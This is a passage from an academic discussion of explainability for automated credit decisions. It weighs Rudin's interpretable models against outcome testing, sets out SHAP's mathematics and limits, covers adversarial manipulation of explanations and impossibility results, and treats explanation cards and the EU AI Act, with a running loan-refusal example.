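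The lender's scorecard has a related weakness, because "debt ratio" looks like a plain fact but comes from an opaque classifier. Rudin's argument would have to apply to every component, including the classifier. The lender could replace the classifier with written rules, such as one that counts equal monthly payments to the same person as loan repayments. This rule would also mislabel the transfers to the applicant's sister, but anyone reading it could predict the mistake before it led to a refusal.

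### How long a readable model can be

Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. SCHUFA's twelve criteria exceed that. An additive model can be somewhat longer and still be useful, because a reader can check one row without keeping the others in mind. But someone comparing two applicants, or looking for several criteria that all penalise young people, has to consider many rows together.

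A large decision tree can be readable for one person's purpose but not for another's. Each added level of yes-or-no questions can double the number of endpoints, so a tree that asks ten questions in a row can have 1,024. An applicant has to follow only her own ten answers, so her explanation stays short. An auditor checking whether the tree's decisions are fair may have to examine every endpoint.

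### Text and images

Short rules are least promising for images and free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. For images, Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of its training pictures. To identify a sparrow, it might match the head, throat and feathers to stored examples and add up the similarities. Early versions were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. The network uses these matches to calculate its answer, so they are not a post-hoc explanation. However, the network also learns what counts as similar, so a reader who sees two matching patches may still not know why the network matched them.

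Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations but argues that in many fields a readable model can no longer take the place of a language model: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli would let a language model read the documents but leave the reasoning to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities. If the facts the language model extracts don't fit together, the network prompts it to check them again.

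In the loan example, such a network could compare each supposed repayment with the credit record. If the record showed no loan, the label on the transfers to the sister would look doubtful. But if the applicant also had a real loan of a similar size, the wrong label might fit the file and go unnoticed. This error would occur when language is translated into the network's variables, which Leonelli acknowledges is still an unsolved problem.

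### What the law could require

Rudin discusses two possible rules, the stricter of which would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performed equally well. France's limit on self-revising algorithms also restricts the choice of model, but it concerns the administration's control over changes to the algorithm rather than readability.

A ban would threaten companies that charge for each prediction, because customers could copy a three-rule list for free. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. She concedes that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work. Readable models can also take more expertise and computing time to build, though she thinks a flawed decision system would cost more.

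Her weaker proposal would let organisations use a black box but make them report how accurate readable alternatives are. They would then have to try building a readable model, and others could judge whether the black box's extra accuracy was worth the loss of clarity. The comparison would depend heavily on which accuracy they reported. In the invented record, the lender's classifier labels 98% of all transactions correctly but only 80% of regular transfers between relatives. If a set of written rules scored 97% overall and 95% on those transfers, the lender could truthfully report that its black box was more accurate, although the rules would have been much better for the applicant.

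## The view that results should be tested instead

Rudin's weaker proposal is to compare a black box's accuracy with that of readable models. Other writers think accuracy is most of what matters. In their view, an organisation should prove that its system gets good results, and regulators should check those results rather than ask how the system works.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, traces this view to what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. On this account, a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. A criminal court sometimes convicts an innocent person, but a verdict can still be justified if the court followed a procedure that usually gets it right. Some supporters, including Durán and Jongsma, whom Buijsman discusses, want expert grounds for trusting a system as well as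 good test results. Software that rated people's criminality from their faces might do well in a test, but experts have no reason to think that faces indicate criminality.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London defends this view for medicine, where a clinical trial can establish that a treatment works before anyone knows why. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium has stabilised patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

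Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return. Trials later showed that they were wrong. London argues that a doctor who chooses a less accurate diagnostic tool because she understands how it reaches its results may harm patients too, by missing diseases or ordering needless tests.

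He therefore wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. He also wants developers to try it on data from different settings and compare it with normal care in trials, and hospitals to keep checking it afterwards.

The comparison is weaker for credit, because a lender often cannot find out whether its decision was right. A biopsy can show whether software was right to flag a mole as cancerous, but when a lender refuses an applicant, nobody learns whether she would have repaid. The lender could approve a random sample of the people its system rejects and see how many repay, but it would have to accept the losses. Doctors and patients also usually want the same result, while a lender may be content with a cautious system that turns away many reliable borrowers.

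### An applicant among the other 5%

Suppose the lender did know who would repay, and its system made the right decision for 95% of 10,000 applicants:

| | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 8,300 | 200 | 8,500 |
| Refused | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 |

The refused applicant is one of the 300 people in the bottom left cell. The system makes the wrong decision for 5% of all applicants, but for 20% of those it refuses (300 of 1,500). The lender could truthfully tell all 1,500 that its system is 95% accurate, but this would not help any of them find out whether their own refusal was a mistake.

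Accuracy still matters to her. Before she applied, someone in her position had only a 3.5% chance of a wrongful refusal (300 of 8,600), and a less accurate system might have doubled it. But after the refusal she needs to know whether the lender got her own case right, and she cannot learn that from an average. Courts let the accused hear the evidence and appeal, rather than defending a conviction by citing their average accuracy. These safeguards are part of what makes the procedure reliable.

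Tests can also miss errors in rare cases. Suppose 0.2% of applicants are sailors whose employers pay them once per voyage, and the system, which looks for a monthly salary, is wrong about 40% of them. A test on 1,000 past applications would include about two sailors, and the system would have a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of being right about both. A larger test could reveal the fault, but only if someone thought to examine sailors separately. A sailor who saw that the lender had recorded no income for five months could point out the fault from that one case.

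### Which decisions need reasons

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to requiring explanations from AI as such. He expects his daughter to explain herself if she hits her brother, but not if she suddenly starts dancing. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, regardless of who or what makes the decision. One of his examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right in 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins would judge it by its accuracy, since an operator can still act if the software misses something.

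Robbins does not extend this argument to loans. He argues that a refusal needs reasons because it can cause serious harm, and concludes that opaque machine learning should not make the decision at all. Lenders could still automate it with rules written by people. His position on credit is therefore closer to Rudin's than to London's.

Robbins also describes a catch-22. An explanation is useful only if someone can tell whether the reasons in it are acceptable. But if the lender already knows which reasons are acceptable, it can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning.

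This underestimates what a lender can learn from data. A lender may know that debts are relevant and skin colour is not, without knowing whether a particular debt ratio should lower an applicant's score by 20 points or 60. Recognising a mistake is also easier than writing a rule that prevents it. An officer who sees a transfer to the applicant's sister labelled "loan repayment" can tell the label is wrong, even if the officer could not write a program that labels every transfer correctly.

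Robbins argues that the explanation should go to the person using the system, because an applicant is unlikely to know whether her debt ratio was high enough to justify a refusal. He is probably right about the threshold, but not about facts that only she knows, such as what her payments were for.

### Whether interpretability is a goal

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and similar words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so no one can say whether a technical feature makes a model interpretable. Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination, and may overlook other ways of achieving that purpose if they treat the lack of interpretability as the problem.

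Buijsman reports an argument that a reliable procedure can justify a decision without an explanation, and that developers can find and reduce discrimination by comparing a model's results for different groups. Taylor similarly recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes to secure the benefits people hoped to get from explanations.

The case for testing results is strongest for discrimination, because explanations of single refusals are a poor way to find a pattern. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell conceded this when they proposed counterfactual explanations. But an auditor needs to know which groups to compare and needs reliable data about them.

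In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argue for explaining the rules as well, because explanations let people judge whether the basis for a decision is justified. A rule can predict repayment and still be wrong for a lender to use. Suppose people who visit a debt advice website default more often, so a model lowers their scores. The rule would improve the model's accuracy, and comparisons by sex or ethnic origin might find nothing wrong. But someone who knew about the rule could object that it punishes people for seeking help.

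A well-known medical case supports critics of this view. Rich Caruana and colleagues were developing models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A readable model trained on the data contained the rule that asthma lowered the risk, probably because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. The researchers feared that a more accurate neural network had learned the same pattern and might lead doctors to send these patients home, so they preferred a model they could correct.

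London replies that such a network could correctly predict patients' risk under normal care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs that care. This is a good argument for restricting the network's use. But a test against past deaths would have counted the asthma rule as a success, and the researchers noticed the danger because they could read the rule.

Selbst and Barocas think that describing a model is sometimes not enough. Statistical rules can defy intuition even when they are easy to state, so people may also need to know why the developers chose the data and the goal. This is compatible with Krishnan's advice to start from the aim. But if the aim is to find unjustified rules, somebody has to see the rules.

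### Whether machines face a stricter standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people expect more openness from machines than from each other. An applicant's clothes may sway a loan officer, and people often invent reasons for a decision afterwards without realising it. Judges sometimes settle on a fair outcome first, then look for a precedent that supports it. Yet a UK House of Lords committee wanted to keep AI systems out of decisions that substantially affect someone's life unless the systems could give "a full and satisfactory explanation".

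Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation but object to extending it to a system's "innards". If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, her friends want to hear that she is saving for a house, not what her neurons were doing. An equivalent explanation of an algorithm's decision would give the weight of each factor, or the change that would have led to a different result. When the stakes are high, they also want performance audited regularly, whether a person or a machine decides.

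Their argument therefore counts against only part of UNESCO's definition. It gives the lender a reason not to explain to the applicant how its neural network works, but she would still be entitled to much of what the Court of Justice required in CK's case.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but argues that their opacity is familiar, because human minds evolved slowly and work much alike. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals. Hill is partly concerned with catastrophic risks, but the argument also applies to discrimination. People have had a long time to learn what human prejudice looks like, whereas a model could disadvantage a group in new ways that are harder to detect. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

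Scale is another possible reason for a stricter standard, since one model can decide millions of cases. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court's rulings also bind everyone in a country, so the standard should depend on the stakes. But a supreme court publishes its reasons, which lawyers can criticise, whereas a lender's model may repeat one error in thousands of private files.

### Justifying a credit score

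Górski applies the comparison with judges to credit decisions. He distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from the reasons that justify it, which philosophers of science call the context of discovery and the context of justification. Nobody asks a judge for a record of her brain activity. But a judge who relies on an expert cannot simply write that the expert decided the case, and Górski holds that a bank that relies on a credit score likewise cannot simply write that the score decided the application.

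His argument has three premises:

1. Explanation, in the technical sense, grew out of the needs of AI developers.
2. Consumers need knowledge that they can act on to protect their interests.
3. The raw results of explanation methods do not give them that knowledge, and nor does a statement that AI was involved.

He concludes that the right to an explanation must include a legal justification. The justification would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connect them in a logical argument.

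The premises support adding a justification, but they are a poor reason to leave out facts about the model. Methods that developers invented for their own use may still produce something useful to others. The third premise is about raw results, which a lender can translate into plain language. For example, "We counted £400 a month as loan repayments" is a fact about what the system did that the applicant could act on at once.

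The refused loan also shows why a justification depends on the model's inputs. The lender might justify the refusal by writing that the law requires it to assess whether borrowers can repay, and that debt repayments take up too much of the applicant's income. The statement about repayments, which is the classifier's output and the scorecard's input, is false. The lender can discover the error only by checking the transactions and their labels. The Consumer Credit Directive, which Górski relies on, requires the assessment to use relevant and accurate information about income and expenses, so the accuracy of the inputs is part of the legal justification.

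Górski's own list also includes the inputs. He cites European data protection guidelines under which an organisation should describe the categories of data it used, why they are pertinent, how it built a profile from them and how the profile affected the decision. Such a justification can leave out the neural network's calculations, but it still has to identify the data that affected the decision to be faithful to what the system did.

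The comparison with judges has another limit. A judge's reasons have some influence on later cases because other courts can cite them, but a letter that an employee writes after a refusal does not change how the model treats the next applicant. Górski suggests that language models could draft such justifications from the case data and the results of explanation methods, supported by logical rules. He warns that these models can present false information as fact, and a well-written letter could make a wrong label harder to notice.

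In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) also put justifiability ahead of explainability for decisions in fields such as health care, criminal justice and finance. A justification is weak if the facts it starts from are wrong.

### How banks and medical regulators test models

Bank supervisors have relied on testing for years. In guidance issued in 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to have their models validated by people independent of the developers. Validation meant checking that a model's design was sound, monitoring it in use and comparing its predictions with what happened. The agencies also expected banks to know a model's limits and restrict its use accordingly.

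Under the 2011 guidance, a bank still had to document a model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it operated, what assumptions it relied on and where it might fail. Suppliers were expected to explain the components and design of the models they sold. These explanations were for the bank's own staff and its supervisors, so they would not have given a refused applicant the reasons for the decision.

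Canada's Guideline E-23 on model risk takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI models at banks and insurers, with closer checks for riskier models. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) describes these companies' task as proving to regulators how their AI makes decisions, and good test results alone would not prove that.

Medical regulators come closer to London's model. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised software that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, without a specialist reading the images. In a trial of 900 patients at primary care clinics, it detected about 87% of cases that were more than mild and correctly cleared about 90% of the other patients. The authorisation covered only adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy.

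Explanations have a different role in US rules on software that advises doctors. Under a 2016 law, some of this software does not count as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The doctor's review then partly replaces the regulator's. If doctors cannot review the basis, the regulator may have to review the software.

### Accurate software and worse decisions

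Even a well-tested model may not improve decisions, because the people using it may not follow its advice. Buijsman describes an experiment in which participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was 86% accurate. This was largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the system.

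People can also trust software too much. In a study of 181 recruiters, those who used an 85% accurate system spent less time on the task and chose candidates less well than those who used a 75% accurate one. A regulator who tested only the software would have preferred the more accurate system, which led to worse decisions, so tests should cover the software and its users together.

Buijsman proposes using opaque systems in ways that let people explain the final decision. One health insurer's software pays straightforward claims automatically and passes the rest to employees, who decide without seeing a recommendation from the software. An employee who refuses a claim can then explain why to the claimant. Blackman, reviewing the debate about medical AI, similarly found a convincing case against black boxes that act alone but not against all systems that lack explanations.

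A lender could likewise approve clear cases automatically and send the others to an officer who sees the bank transactions but not the classifier's labels or the score. The officer might recognise the payments to the applicant's sister, and could ask about them. This would take more staff time. Officers also have prejudices and make mistakes, so the lender would have to test their decisions as carefully as it tests its software.

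## Do explanation methods report what the model did?

A lender that keeps an opaque model usually relies on post-hoc explanations to work out its reasons for a refusal. Both Rudin and the US consumer finance regulator have questioned how accurate these explanations are. Other researchers have tried to establish what they reveal about a model. Much of their work concerns SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

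### How SHAP divides up a result

SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output, and divides it among the inputs using a formula from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players.

To find out how much the applicant's debt ratio contributed, a program compares the model's output with and without her debt ratio. The model needs some value for every input, so "without" means putting in other people's debt ratios and averaging the results. Let v(J) be the average output when the inputs in a set J have the applicant's values and the rest come from other people. If the model has d inputs, the contribution of input j is

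φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

where the sum covers every set J that does not contain j. The second bracket is the change in the average output when input j takes the applicant's value too. That change can depend on which other inputs already have her values, so the formula averages it over every order in which the inputs could take them.

The contributions always add up to the whole gap. On the lender's scorecard, they equal the differences from the average applicant found by subtraction. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million possible sets of inputs, so programs often estimate the contributions from a sample of those sets.

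### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose two models take the same two yes-or-no inputs, a and b, which are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Model A outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Model B outputs 1 − 0.5a − 0.5b. Both models give 0 to an applicant whose inputs are both 1.

| Inputs set to the applicant's values | Average output of model A | Average output of model B |
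|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only a | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Only b | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

With two inputs there are two orders, and each has a weight of ½. In model A, the contribution of a is ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (0 − 0.5) = −0.25. In model B, it is ½ (0.25 − 0.5) + ½ (0 − 0.25), which is also −0.25. The calculation for b is the same, so SHAP gives both inputs −0.25 in both models.

The applicant would therefore get the same explanation from either model, but she would need different advice. Changing one input raises model A's output to 1 and model B's to 0.5. Changing both leaves model A's output at 0 and raises model B's to 1. A lender that approves only applicants with an output of 1 should tell her to change exactly one input under model A and both under model B.

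Neither explanation contains a mistake. The calculation is exact, so Rudin's objection to explanations that imitate a model imperfectly does not apply, and the numbers correctly divide the gap between 0 and the average of 0.5. But a reader can be misled by treating these numbers as a prediction of what changing an input would do. In model A, the effect of each input depends on the other, which a list with one number per input cannot show.

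### Six methods and different reasons

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same result. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 of them at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

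The researchers then compared six methods on several datasets, including records of 4,937 defendants with COMPAS scores and 1,000 German loan applicants. Besides SHAP, they used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the opaque model's outputs for slightly altered versions of a case. The other four use gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each input. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on the loan data, which had 20 inputs instead of seven. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model.

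These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while SHAP compares a person with the average, so their rankings can differ for the same reason that the scorecard had two correct rankings. But somebody still has to decide which explanation to use. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked them to choose. In 86% of the responses, participants either followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

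### Explanations from a party with something to hide

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest provider could manipulate both methods so that their explanations hid a model's bias. SHAP is open to manipulation partly because it mixes one person's data with other people's, which can produce applicants who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history. A lender could change how its model treats only these impossible applicants, and so change the attributions without changing any real decision.

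*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that an ordinary conflict of interest is enough to make explanations unreliable. It calls a context cooperative if the people who give and receive an explanation want the same thing, as when engineers debug their own model. A loan refusal is adversarial, because the bank knows the customer may use the explanation against it. The bank can choose among methods and settings that produce different explanations, and the customer cannot tell whether it chose the most accurate explanation or the one that is hardest to contest.

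An outside examiner would also have difficulty, because she could often check only that the explanation is consistent with the decision. Bordt and colleagues argue that if she can run the model herself, she would do better to test its decisions directly. They conclude that legislators who do not want to leave deployers any discretion should forbid black-box models for such decisions.

They wrote before the Court of Justice required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". That requirement rules out false explanations, but a lender may still be able to choose among several accurate ones. The lender's and borrower's interests can also overlap. A lender that refuses a reliable borrower because of a mislabelled transfer loses a customer, so it has some reason to look for the error. It has much less reason to reveal that its model disadvantages a particular group.

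### Predicting the effect of a change

The two-model example illustrates a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which covers methods that are "complete" and "linear". A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between a person's output and the average output. When a model only adds up separate effects, a linear method gives each input the attribution it would have on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference case to the actual one.

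Suppose someone sees the attribution for an input and has to guess whether raising the input would raise or lower the output. Let p be her lowest chance of being right among all the models in which the output would rise, and q her lowest chance among those in which it would fall. If she ignores the attribution and tosses a coin, p + q = 1. The theorem states that no way of using the attribution can guarantee her more:

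p + q ≤ 1

The proof shows that for any attribution and any behaviour of the model close to the person's actual values, some model has both. The theorem applies to model types, such as ordinary neural networks, that can represent functions made of several straight pieces. It does not apply to linear models, for which these methods give the right answer.

A worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They compared the conclusions a user would draw from the attributions with how the model's output changed when they varied the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but a user would not know in advance when to trust them.

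They propose running the model many times with different inputs instead. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in any of ten inputs moves the output by more than 1%. The test gives no false positives and detects a real effect over 90% of the time, provided the output cannot change faster than the inputs. Testing one specific change takes far fewer runs. If the lender reruns the refused applicant's file with the transfer to her sister labelled correctly, it will get 200 points on the first run.

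Rankings have a further problem when two inputs carry almost the same information, as debt ratio and total monthly repayments might. Retraining the model can then shift its reliance from one to the other without making it less accurate. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a proof, checked with the software Lean, that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. A lender whose letters faithfully rank every input may therefore give a different main reason for an identical application after retraining the model.

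### When an explanation is informative

An explanation that fails to predict the effect of a change could still reveal something else about the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) therefore set a much lower standard by asking whether an explanation rules out anything at all about the model's results for other people. They first published their findings in August 2025 and revised the definition in a version dated November 2026.

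The definition starts from what the reader already knows. Let F be all the models she considers possible, for example all decision trees. Once she learns her own result, only the models that give her that result remain, and these form the set F_predict. Once she receives the explanation, only those that would also produce this explanation remain, and these form F_explain. Now take a random sample S of other people and list every combination of results that the remaining models could give them. The explanation is informative if, with a probability above zero,

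F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S

where "|S" means that only the results for the sample count. In other words, at least one combination was possible before the explanation and is impossible after it. An uninformative explanation rules out no combination of results, however large the sample.

Günther and colleagues apply this test to several methods, including anchors. An anchor gives a rule that covers the person's case, such as "applicants with a recent default and no savings", and the share of people covered by that rule who get the same result.

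| Method | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Any differentiable function | The gradients are limited and change gradually |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one for each input | The model is a tree with a known maximum depth |
| Anchors | A tree of any depth, when the rule has exceptions | The tree has a known maximum depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
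| Counterfactuals that may not be the closest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| The closest counterfactual | None of the types tested | The model is a tree of any depth or a continuous function |

The proof for SHAP uses the fact that an applicant's attributions depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for real or imaginary people who share at least one exact value with her. A tree of unlimited depth can place everyone else in the sample in tiny compartments that contain none of these people, and assign those compartments any results without changing her attributions. A tree with at most K yes-or-no questions in a row has at most 2ᴷ compartments, which is too few to do this when the sample is large enough.

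The negative results for gradients, SHAP and counterfactuals hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more does not solve the problem. They hold even for SHAP on additive models, where its attributions are exactly right. For example, if a debt ratio of 35% lowered a score by 20 points, we still can't be certain what a ratio of 34% would do, because the deduction could change abruptly anywhere between the two.

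SHAP values alone are not enough for a regulator. If she knows only that a lender uses a decision tree of unknown depth, she cannot use the SHAP values for a refusal to conclude anything with certainty about a sample of other applicants, even if the lender is honest. She could ask the lender to document a limit on the tree's depth, or to show that the output changes little among similar applicants. If she has access to the model, she can test it instead of inferring its behaviour from explanations.

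The theorems cover only tabular data with inputs that vary continuously, and only conclusions that are certain. Lenders seldom use models whose outputs jump around at random, so an explanation might still support a probable conclusion, but Günther and colleagues leave that possibility to later research. They also regard informativeness as a minimum. Under their definition, the SHAP values for the two yes-or-no inputs are informative because they rule out a model that always outputs 0, but they still do not show whether the model is A or B.

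The definition also measures only what the refused applicant learns about the model, on the assumption that she already knows her own inputs. But a letter that listed her debt ratio and the labels behind it would be very useful to her, even if it revealed nothing about how the model treats anyone else.

### Counterfactuals that stop working

The difference between the last two rows of the table affects how much an applicant learns. If a counterfactual is the closest one, every smaller change would have left the refusal in place, so the applicant learns the outcome for a range of cases. But the programs that lenders would use search for a nearby change without guaranteeing that no closer one exists, so the applicant learns the outcome only for that one change.

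*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes how an explanation could mislead a borrower. A 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account learns that she would get a loan if she had $14,000 in it. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that $15,000 would be at least as good as $14,000, and that being two years older will not change the result. She may also tell a friend in a similar position to do the same.

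A complex model can violate all three assumptions. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, to predict whether people in California had high or low incomes. For one person, the counterfactual correctly gave a number of working hours that would change the prediction from low to high. But if that person took it as advice and worked slightly more, the prediction would change back to low.

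### Explanation cards

As a remedy, Günther and colleagues propose an explanation card, which supplements an explanation with the range in which it holds and instructions for reading it. The lender has access to the model, so it should check which conclusions are valid instead of leaving the applicant to guess.

Their example of a loan card uses a decision tree trained on German credit data with amounts in Deutschmarks. It contains four pieces of information:

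- **The suggested change.** The applicant has no savings and would get the loan with savings of 100 DM.
- **Where it holds.** The advice remains valid for any savings above 100 DM, as long as she does not open a checking account. Her housing and other credit make no difference.
- **What could undo it.** A new job or a change in the number of people who depend on her might lead to another refusal.
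- **Who else it applies to.** The advice also works for similar applicants under 26.5 years old who have no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings.

The card is useful even to someone who does not plan to apply again. An applicant who sees it could reasonably ask why opening a checking account might lose her the loan, which she would not have known to ask from the counterfactual alone.

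The researchers also proved that a counterfactual for a continuous model is informative if it states such a guaranteed range around either the suggested values or the applicant's own, and uninformative if it has no guaranteed range. The range may be tiny, but the applicant can at least see this on the card. For the invented lender, a card based on the scorecard would state that 40 more points for debt ratio are enough only if the applicant loses no points elsewhere.

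The loan card is a favourable example, because a program can easily find the range in a decision tree by collecting the conditions along the path to an approval. Lenders most need such cards for neural networks and large forests, where finding a useful range and proving that it holds would be much harder.

The second example is a SHAP card for a doctor who wants to understand a prediction of heart disease. It plots the attributions for age among the 50 most similar patients, and two lines show the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when a program varies their ages. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not treat the attributions as the effect of age. In one of the study's cases, the attributions rose with age, but the model predicted a lower risk for the patient when a program increased his age.

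SHAP can be more useful within a group of similar people, because a model that is complicated overall may be close to additive there. Günther and colleagues measure how much an input's attribution varies among people with the same value for that input. If this variance averages at most ε for each of d inputs, an additive model can approximate the original model within the group with a mean squared error of at most d²ε.

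The researchers argue that cards could help providers of high-risk systems comply with Article 13 of the AI Act, and that deployers could then use the cards to prepare explanations under Article 86. They also mention the GDPR right that the Court of Justice recognised in CK's case. They present this as a possible route to compliance, and harmonised standards may yet require something different.

The loan card would not satisfy Article 86 by itself, because it does not describe the AI system's role in the procedure, such as whether an officer reviewed the file. The researchers have not yet tested whether applicants or doctors understand the cards.

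### A ranking against the AI Act

In an April 2026 study, Sovrano and colleagues tried to identify which explanation methods best fit the AI Act. They went through 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and kept ten methods that at least ten surveys mentioned. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers revised every one after reviewing the literature.

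They also decided which properties each part of the Act requires, giving a mandatory property a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. A method's total is the average of its three group scores. Before scoring, they excluded methods that did not suit the purpose. LIME, for instance, explains only single results, so they excluded it from the scoring for the general technical documentation under Article 11.

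SHAP ranked first every time, scoring 0.80 for explanations to affected people under Article 86, 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14, and 0.76 for technical documentation. RuleSHAP uses SHAP to build a set of rules that imitates the model.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity (higher is simpler) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
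| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

SHAP's lead depends on its perfect scores for the two properties that make up faithfulness. The first is crediting only inputs that influence the output. That score is fair for the version of SHAP described above, since an input that the model ignores always gets zero. The second is missing no input that matters. That score is hard to reconcile with the finding by Bilodeau and colleagues that a model can be sensitive to an input with an attribution of zero. If SHAP scored 3 out of 5 for the second property, its total for Article 86 would fall to 0.73, and it would still come first. If it scored 3 for both, its total would fall to 0.67, slightly behind anchors.

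The authors tested their ranking by raising and lowering the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the order did not change. They did not vary the scores for the methods themselves, which are more doubtful. They state that a high total does not prove compliance and that the scores are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods. A lender could reasonably use the ranking to decide which methods to try, but not as evidence that its letters to applicants are faithful.

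### What these methods can be used for

The usefulness of an explanation method depends on the model and on what the reader wants to know.

| Question | Suitable method | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this score below average? | SHAP | The model is additive, at least among similar people |
| Would this change have altered the result? | Running the model again | The lender also reruns every other component that the change affects |
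| How could I get a different result? | A counterfactual with a stated range | The person can make the change, and the lender keeps the same model |
| Does the model respond to this input? | Many runs with different values | The tester has access to the model |
| Where might the model have a fault? | Any of these methods | An engineer checks what the method suggests |

The conditions are easiest to meet for simple models, where these methods are least needed. Günther and colleagues suspect that useful explanations of every individual result are possible only if the model is already simple. That supports Rudin's preference for readable models, but not a complete ban on post-hoc explanations. If a company keeps a simple model secret, its customers could still benefit from a counterfactual with a guaranteed range. Engineers can also use an unreliable explanation as a clue, because they can run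 the model to check it.

SHAP and counterfactuals work on the lender's scorecard, but they take the debt ratio as given. To find the mislabelled transfer, the lender has to look at what the classifier passed to the scorecard.

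## Can the contribution of internal parts be traced?

The lender can see from the labels that the classifier counted the transfers to the applicant's sister as loan repayments. But UNESCO's definition of explainability also covers how much each component contributed to the outcome, so the lender would have to measure how much those labels affected the decision. This is fairly easy when the components are separate programs and the lender has saved the data passed between them, but much harder for the parts inside a neural network.

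### Passing contributions back through a chain

Explaining only the last model in a chain can hide the inputs that matter. If a bank's model relies mainly on a credit score from another company, the bank can truthfully name the score as its main reason, but the applicant won't know what lowered it. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) describes a way to trace contributions back from the final result to the original data.

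The method starts with the last model and calculates how much each input contributed to its output, using SHAP or a similar method. If one of these inputs came from an earlier model, the method divides its contribution among the earlier model's inputs:

cᵢ = dᵢ × C / D

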